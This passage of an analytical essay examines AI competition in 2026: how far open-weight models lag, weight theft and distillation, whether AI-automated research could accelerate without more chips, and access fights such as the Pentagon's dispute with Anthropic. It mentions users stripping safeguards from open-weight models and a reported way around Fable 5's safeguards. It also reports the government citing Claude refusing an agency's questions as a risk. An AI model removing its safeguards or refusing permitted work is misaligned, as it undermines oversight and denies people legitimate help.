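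The lag is also shortest on the day a developer releases an open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind, because nobody had published the weights of a better model. Someone who builds a business on open-weight models has to work with the average lag, which is longer than the lag at release.

Developers can narrow the measured gap by preparing their models for well-known tests, and closed developers do this too. In November, according to PYMNTS, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that developers could not train on most of it. The index covers knowledge work, coding, science and general questions in equal parts, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as mainly a test of English text. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model works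 in Swahili, and a single average can hide a large weakness such as Kimi K3's in attacking browsers. AISI's figures cover only one field and don't support conclusions about others. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Raschka notes that the largest omission is models that closed developers have not released. If a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, an open-weight model that is four months behind on the index is eight months behind the company.

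Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could already do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They added that nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. The claim about R1 is sweeping, but it fits the idea that a model becomes a substitute for the leading one once it passes a certain level of quality, even if the leader has since improved.

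However, the best open-weight models need more and more hardware to run. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At Mistral's ratio, it would need about 1,700 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, so each copy would take at least 22 H100s. Few people own that many, so most users have to rent them or pay a company that has them for the model's answers. Smaller models lag further behind the frontier but run almost anywhere. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, called a model with only 27 billion parameters "truly astonishing".

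### What a thief would gain

Stealing the weights of the best closed model would remove the lag immediately. The theft would involve little data by modern standards. At 8 bits per parameter, a model of Large 4's size fits on a two-terabyte portable disk and could be transferred over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two and a half hours.

A criminal group with 16 H100s could run one copy, while a government with 100,000 could run thousands. Theft would therefore most benefit an actor that already has many chips but a worse model, such as a rival state. It could run many copies of the leader's model and start its own post-training from the stolen weights. But it would have to write software to run the model, because developers publish such software for open-weight models but not for closed ones.

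A stolen model loses its advantage as others catch up. If open-weight models are four months behind, stealing a model on the day of its release gives the thief about four months before something equally good is free to download. Stealing a model that the developer has kept for internal use, or one with rare skills that open-weight models lack, could add several months. A model with dangerous skills can remain a risk after this advantage is gone, because nobody can recall the copies, and AISI notes that users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards.

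### Distillation

A rival can get some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger model's answers. If those answers include worked solutions, the weaker model learns how to approach a problem as well as what to conclude. It learns little about subjects nobody asked about, and nothing directly from questions the stronger model refused to answer. The rival also needs a good base model of its own to start from.

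Training on another model's answers takes little computing. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected 13 million exchanges from Claude. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, they come to 65 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what a large pre-training run uses. Training a model with 52 billion active parameters on all of them once would take 1,000 H100s about 14 hours. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the answers would have cost $1.3 million. A shortage of chips would not stop anyone from doing this, so the leader's control over who may query its model matters more.

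That control is hard to exercise because copying can look like ordinary use and countermeasures can affect legitimate users. If 13 million exchanges were spread over 20,000 accounts, each account would average 650, which an honest programmer might exceed in a few weeks. Anthropic's short-lived policy of quietly giving worse answers to suspected competitors angered researchers who were not copying anything.

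In the summer of 2026 the dispute reached the White House. The Decoder reports that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under American export controls. Kratsios's government wants American developers to stay ahead, so his accusation needs independent support. His two claims also suggest different explanations for Kimi K3's quality, because Moonshot would have needed less help from Claude if it had a large supply of the newest chips.

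The Decoder sees some support for the distillation claim in Kimi K3's uneven results. The model nearly matched leading American ones on general tests but scored 32% on the browser test, where they averaged 76%. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacking computers, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little on the subject. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the filters switched off, so they measured skills that paying customers can hardly access. On this reading, Kimi K3 is strong only in subjects where Claude would answer Moonshot's questions.

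There are other explanations. American developers had made unusually large advances in hacking shortly before, and any model a few months behind would have missed them. Moonshot may also have cared more about coding and office work, which bring in customers. GLM-5.3 likewise lags by six to seven months in hacking, more than the general lag of about four months for open-weight models. If distillation explained the whole difference, it would have shortened the general lag by two or three months. That estimate is probably too high, given the other explanations, although distillation might also help with hacking, since general coding skill carries over.

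Being able to train on a strong model's outputs doesn't guarantee a good model either. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which it could train on the outputs of its own best models. Epoch AI estimates that the training used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Eleven days earlier, Alibaba had released a Qwen3 model trained with nearly the same compute, and it scored 146 on Epoch AI's index, against 141 for OpenAI's. The margins of error overlap, and OpenAI may have deliberately limited its model or cared more about keeping it small. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers owe most of their progress to copying.

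Outsiders can't settle the question from published records. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. A developer that had copied nothing could help its case by publishing such an account, but that would also reveal its methods to competitors and perhaps give evidence to authors who want to sue it.

### If the leaders stopped sharing

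If a leader kept its best model for itself, followers would immediately lose the ability to distill it. They would still have their own researchers, published methods and every open-weight model already released. If their lag in hacking is a fair guide to how they would progress without distilling the leader's model, they would fall from about four months behind to six or seven. They could fall further behind if the leader also stopped publishing research or its employees stopped moving to other companies.

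Most users can run a model but not train one, so they also need at least one capable developer to keep publishing weights. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists others, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through the company's servers. A developer that has gained customers with free models may charge for the next one.

More developers published model weights in 2026. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported that Nvidia and the developer Reflection had released models for companies to run on their own servers, after Chinese developers had led for most of the year. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. According to Mozilla, the American government considered a ban affecting open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

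Amazon and Nvidia have a commercial reason to keep giving model weights away. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents them out, so both earn money when people run a free model, and neither wants all its customers to depend on OpenAI or Anthropic. Owners of scarce hardware may give weights away because they make their profit on the hardware. Doing so weakens the leading developers' hold over customers and strengthens that of the hardware owners.

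If every developer stopped publishing weights, the public could still use the models already released. But the best models have been improving by about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, an 8-point gap between the released models and the best ones would grow to 23 points after a year, or about a year and a half of progress, unless someone with enough chips trained a better model and released it.

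## Whether AI research can speed up without more hardware

A developer that kept its best model to itself would extend its lead much faster if the model could also speed up the developer's research. Research involves choosing what to try, writing the code, and running experiments to find out what works. AI systems could supply enormous amounts of thinking for the first two, but experiments use chips. How much AI could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

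### A ceiling on speed

Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it gives the speed at which software improves, Y, for a developer with research compute K and research labour L, whether the labour comes from people or from AI:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The units are chosen so that K, L and Y all equal 1 today. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labour, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a developer that minimises its costs will use about 2% more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

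Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5, research can never go faster than 4 times today's speed if ρ is −0.5, or 32 times if ρ is −0.2, no matter how many AI researchers the developer runs.

When ρ = −1, research is like a one-year project in which researchers spend six months thinking and six months waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take six months, so research could at most double in speed.

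The table shows how many times faster than today research would go with more labour and the same compute. All the columns except the last use a = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 | 4.2 |
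| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Forethought's forecast of a software intelligence explosion used ρ = 0, which puts no ceiling on how much adding labour can speed up research. Using ρ = −0.2 instead would change the result modestly with 100 times the labour, but very greatly with a million times.

The ceiling also depends heavily on a. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that if a developer spends its research budget efficiently, the share that goes to compute shows how much compute matters. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent roughly three times as much on research and training compute as on staff, so compute's share was about three quarters. With a = 0.75, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 4. The spending figures are a rough guide, because they include training runs that aren't experiments and staff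 who do no research.

Davidson sets out the case for a compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) before arguing against it. He quotes Epoch AI, which used an estimate from American manufacturing of how easily labour replaces capital (σ = 0.7). That estimate would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. As Davidson understands it, economists' estimates of ρ, which expresses the same substitutability on a different scale, range from −1.2 to −0.15. This would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the present speed. Progress would also slow after reaching the ceiling, because new ideas get harder to find.

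### What four developers bought

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore estimates σ from the choices of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek), using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how developers respond to prices. If chips can easily replace researchers, a developer should buy many more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute leads a developer to use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a fixed amount of hardware puts no ceiling on the speed of research.

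As frontier models grow, a developer may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

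Both estimates are based on the same purchases, but they measure price differently. The price of a unit of computing fell sharply over the decade while developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, which implies that they were using it in place of other things. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than computing prices fell. For example, if computing costs a tenth as much and the largest run needs 100 times as much of it, an experiment at 1% of that size costs ten times as much as before. By this measure, developers spent a larger share on computing even as it became more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

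The best way to measure research compute depends on whether small experiments reliably predict which methods will work in a large model. If they do, raw compute is the better measure, and a developer can do a lot with a fixed stock of chips. If methods must be tested near full scale, the number of large experiments limits progress. Whitfill and Wu think an intelligence explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find so quickly that human researchers could cause one without AI, which they consider implausible.

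The data are weak for both estimates. Developers don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on how the number of employees changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has varied.

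The estimate for raw compute also depends on how the price of compute is calculated, and a different method lowered it to 0.89. The paper describes this as a similar result, but the estimate is now below 1 instead of above it, which implies a ceiling on how fast research can go without more hardware. With a = 0.5, that ceiling would be about 330 times today's speed, too high to matter for a long time. With a = 0.75, it would be about 11 times today's speed.

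### Davidson's reasons for expecting a high ceiling

Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He points out that estimates from other industries usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The formula supports his point. With a = 0.5, doubling labour speeds up research by 37% if ρ is −0.5 and by 41% if ρ is 0, and that difference would be very hard to detect in messy data. But extra labour alone can never speed up research more than fourfold if ρ is −0.5, while there is no such limit if ρ is 0.

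Economists tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because businesses find methods that suit whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks AI researchers could similarly reorganise their work within days or weeks, although they might need slow experiments to find out which new methods work.

Estimates from other industries also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This suggests that talent matters a lot. But if the formula counts better researchers simply as more labour, they run into the same ceiling, which they can raise only by learning more from each experiment.

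Davidson's strongest argument, which he also made with Eth, is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. He answers the possible objection that only near-frontier experiments count by arguing that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer of these experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is a good reason to doubt the estimate of −0.10, although fast growth in the number of researchers could have made up for the decline in experiments.

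Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains came from methods that work best at large scale, which counts against Davidson's argument. Epoch AI considers such methods a compute bottleneck. A team limited to small experiments might reject a method that would have worked very well in a large model.

Davidson also finds a low limit on the speed-up implausible. He thinks unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could speed up progress at least tenfold, and probably at least 30-fold, by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the software. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably believe in a lower limit. He adds that a few routes to better AI, such as improving the programs that let a finished model use tools, may need little experimental compute, and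 that developers would switch to whichever route worked.

He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware, at 10–40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a threefold gain per year, and at that rate software would take ten and a half years to improve that much. Forethought's 60% estimate is for a much smaller gain, three years of progress in one year, so it doesn't contradict his.

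### How much AI already helps

Most evidence from inside AI companies is self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude is speeding up the company's work and that, "given enough compute", the trend points to an AI that can design its own successor, though "we are not there yet". Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries.

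In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes how the company divided this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. The figure measures who directs the work, not how quickly it gets done, so Claude could lead a quarter of all projects even if each still had to wait for its experiments.

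*AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports on a less encouraging outside test by researchers at several universities and the UK's AI Security Institute. The agents did the engineering for two research questions themselves, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to show how often AI would fail, and a developer could spend far more than $3,000.

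*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, estimates how much AI would have to help with AI research before progress accelerated without more chips or people. Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He and a co-author say in a note for METR (2026) that they want to know whether to expect an acceleration because METR assesses the risks of future models.

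The economists measure capability on Epoch AI's index.

1. Software has to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point, if training compute stays the same.
2. In the past, software efficiency has grown about as fast as the research effort behind it, with both roughly tripling each year.
3. A one-point improvement in AI therefore has to increase research effort by at least 15% to produce the next point without slowing down.

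The economists estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Reaching 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and they suspect that even the fourfold figure is too high.

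This conclusion depends on the assumed rate of software progress. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, the same research effort produces about twice as much progress. The threshold then falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, which is below the threshold under either assumption.

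The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers and found that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have been tiny to begin with, but companies are unlikely to use scarce research compute this way unless they think it is worthwhile.

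An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If a training process has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute can fall by at most half before progress stalls. The acceleration could also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

The production function treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

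If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, research is limited by how fast people can do the tasks that AI can't. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, which means that doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. With unlimited AI labour, research could become about six times as fast if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370 times as fast if it could do nine tenths. If AI could do 26% of tasks, the share that Claude leads at Anthropic, research could only about double in speed. But AI can probably do some tasks that it doesn't yet lead.

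If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks. The developer can replace people with AI, but it can't keep increasing the total amount of research.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each by comparing how fast it improves with how fast research effort grows. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1, the same threshold as for Eth and Davidson's r. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while research staff at frontier developers has grown about 2.4-fold. These rates give an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

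Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate relies on METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's test that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work it couldn't do before. This figure is too high if some short research tasks, such as choosing a promising question, are hard for AI because they require good judgement.

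Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers, and 49% produced an explosion. He warns against treating this figure as a probability, because the historical data are too noisy. He has more confidence that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since its return was lower than the capability return in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

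Davidson's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments. A rough calculation suggests that accounting for experimental compute lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.47 for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. The calculation assumes that staff and experiments contribute equally to research and that ρ is 0, the value most favourable to Davidson's range. Experimental compute has been growing about threefold a year, so under these assumptions some of the past gain in efficiency came from growth that this developer would have to do without. Better software would still reduce the compute each experiment needs, but it did so in the past too, so the historical figures already include this benefit.

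*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the opposite simplification. Its main model assumes that algorithms improve only through experimental compute, so extra AI researchers can't speed up progress. Because this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, the model's results can't count as evidence against one.

Adding AI researchers also helps little unless they can work together. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by either the researchers and equipment or the methods for dividing up work and combining results, whichever is scarcer. A million AI researchers would achieve little if most of them repeated each other's experiments or waited for the same result. Companies are already developing ways to coordinate teams of AI agents, so this limit may loosen over time.

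### Testing it directly

A developer could learn much more from an experiment than economists can from old spending records. The developer could randomly give some research teams extra labour, others extra compute and others both, then compare their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper, or instead asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

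Doubling a team's labour would reveal little about ρ, since the formula predicts nearly the same result for very different values. But a developer could give a team 100 times as much AI labour, which it could never do with people. With a = 0.5, the team would work about 3 times as fast if ρ were −0.5, 10 times as fast if ρ were 0, and 35 times as fast if Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 for σ were right. Even a small trial could distinguish between these outcomes if it had a good measure of progress.

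A test of whether AI research can speed up without more hardware would have to last long enough for teams to reorganise their work, and check whether methods discovered in small experiments still work in a frontier training run. Only a few companies can afford such a run, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results secret, especially if they find that AI labour can replace compute.

### How a ceiling affects the leader's rivals

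A ceiling on research speed limits every developer, but the ceiling is higher for those with more compute. Suppose two developers both have practically unlimited AI labour and one has twice as much research compute. If ρ is negative, the one with more compute does research twice as fast. If both instead had the same number of human researchers and little help from AI, its advantage would be smaller, for example 37% with ρ = −0.5 and a = 0.5. Automation therefore makes chips more important in deciding who leads, because a rival can no longer make up for a lack of chips by hiring more people.

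If compute is the bottleneck, each developer's progress will depend largely on its share of the chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used nearly three times as many chips as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, so it could do research nearly three times as fast if both used the same fraction of their chips for it. The developer with the most chips would keep its lead as long as suppliers kept selling to it. Those suppliers would also have power over it, because better software could not make up for lost chips.

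If AI labour can replace compute, the first developer to automate its research could pull ahead of rivals with more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that even small differences in technical skill between companies could then become large differences in capability and power. Suppliers of compute would also have less influence over the leading developer.

A small lead can grow even under a low ceiling. Suppose again that a leader is six months ahead and automates its research, while its rival continues at the old pace for six months before automating too. The table shows the largest gap that could open by the time the rival automates, measured in months of progress at the old pace. The last column assumes that half of ordinary progress comes from hardware, which keeps improving at its usual rate for both.

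| Maximum speed of software research | Gap if all progress comes from software | Gap if half comes from software |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 times today's | 24 months | 15 months |
| 32 times today's | 192 months | 99 months |

These are upper limits, because the leader might take a long time to reach its maximum speed. At 32 times today's speed, it would probably also run out of easy discoveries within the six months. But even a fourfold limit, which would rule out an explosion, could let the leader extend its lead over the rival in that time by more than a year of progress at today's speed.

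Whether the rival catches up depends on how many chips it has. In the middle row, suppose all progress comes from software and both developers have now automated their research. If they have equal compute, both work at four times the old pace, and the gap stays at 24 months until ideas get harder for the leader to find. If the rival has half the leader's compute, it works at twice the old pace, and the gap grows by two months every month. If the rival has twice the leader's compute, it works at eight times the old pace and catches up in six months.

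## Whether holding the best model gives power over everyone else

A developer with the best model has complete power over everyone else only if others need the model, have no substitute, can't catch up soon and can't force the developer to change its terms. These conditions can be tested against several 2026 decisions about access to leading models.

### Anthropic and Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, to only about 50 organisations, which would use it to look for flaws in their own programs before attackers did. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and in June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of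 organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but at most one in a thousand of them had Mythos Preview at that point.

Those left out still benefited, because a partner that fixes a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. They also waited only about two months for most of the model's abilities other than hacking. In the first half of June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block risky requests. The hacking abilities stayed restricted much longer. In mid-November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still offered the newest version only to organisations it had vetted, although any security team could apply.

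Anthropic decided which companies got access first, and the smaller competitors of those it chose had no say. It named 11 outside launch partners, five of which (Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) also supply or finance its computing. Billions of people depend on these five companies' products, so Anthropic had a good reason to include them whether or not it wanted to please its suppliers.

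Substitutes for Mythos appeared within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar advance in hacking that April, and Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's own general-purpose model, Opus 5.5, also caught up. With its safeguards off, it scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. By then a good enough model existed, but most outsiders lacked permission to use its advanced cyber capabilities, which Anthropic gives only to customers it has vetted.

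### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI planned to sell its Astra model widely but restricted one set of abilities. OpenAI said on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get these abilities first, and more defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue, for which OpenAI gave no date. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the American government and companies that OpenAI declined to name. A bank outside the group therefore could not find out whether its competitors were in it.

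Other tools could do some of the same work. In August OpenAI had given vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its previous model that refuses fewer security requests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Organisations could also apply to Anthropic or hire one of OpenAI's approved security partners, which may use OpenAI's restricted models on a customer's behalf but may not pass on access. Anyone both developers turned down could still use an open-weight model, which would be about six months behind in hacking.

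OpenAI and Anthropic had a good reason for these limits, since criminals could use the same abilities. But the companies still decide who gets access. A developer that used safety as a pretext for keeping its best model to itself, as Forethought fears, might start in much the same way.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In mid-August, SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, bought Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI that lets users choose among several developers' models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced on 28 August that OpenAI would end Cursor's access on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not trust Elon Musk's companies to respect its terms. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice it provided for, 76 days.

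Cursor's users had alternatives. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that they could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. They could also choose another developer's model or switch to Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. IDC thought the withdrawal would strengthen Codex, so OpenAI had a commercial motive in addition to its stated one.

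OpenAI did not cut off Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. It extended access at the deadline and signed a new agreement on 2 December that also covers Astra, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The agreement includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company published the financial terms.

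OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats two guesses by TechCrunch: OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. If the second guess is right, SpaceX's chips helped Cursor keep access to OpenAI's models. A start-up without data centres or a rich owner would have had less to bargain with.

### The order of 12 June

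The American government overruled Anthropic in one day. On the afternoon of 12 June, the company received an order under export-control rules to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers, but its other models stayed available (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

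The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and said that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same minor flaws without a workaround. Anthropic later said that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon (MLex, 2026). There is no evidence that Amazon, which supplies Anthropic and competes with it, wanted the models switched off.

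The government lifted the order after about three weeks, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 became available again worldwide, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations. Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad, which gave officials a part in choosing who got the model. DW adds that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

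### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. Talks collapsed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The label lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

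Anthropic could not impose its terms, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI and xAI accepted a compromise that Anthropic had reportedly rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI kept some control. It says it runs the models in the cloud with safeguards it chooses and will not install them on military devices. Replacing Anthropic's models also took time. The military used them in the Iran war even after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

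The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. In August, a federal judge in California cancelled the first as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a system.

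The appeals court did not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes how the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and the majority found this concern reasonable. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could let the government exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

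Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied in November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

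So far neither side has forced the other to give in. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but investors still bought a record amount of its shares in November. The Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude and keep it out of its contractors' work, but neither power gets it a version of Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

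### European fines and a voluntary accord

The European Union can act against a developer without being its customer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2.1 billion, less than the company spends on compute in three weeks. Losing the European market would cost it much more. But the Commission has less power over a model that an American company never offers in Europe, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

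In late September six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as the companies' promise to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

### When officials become the gatekeepers

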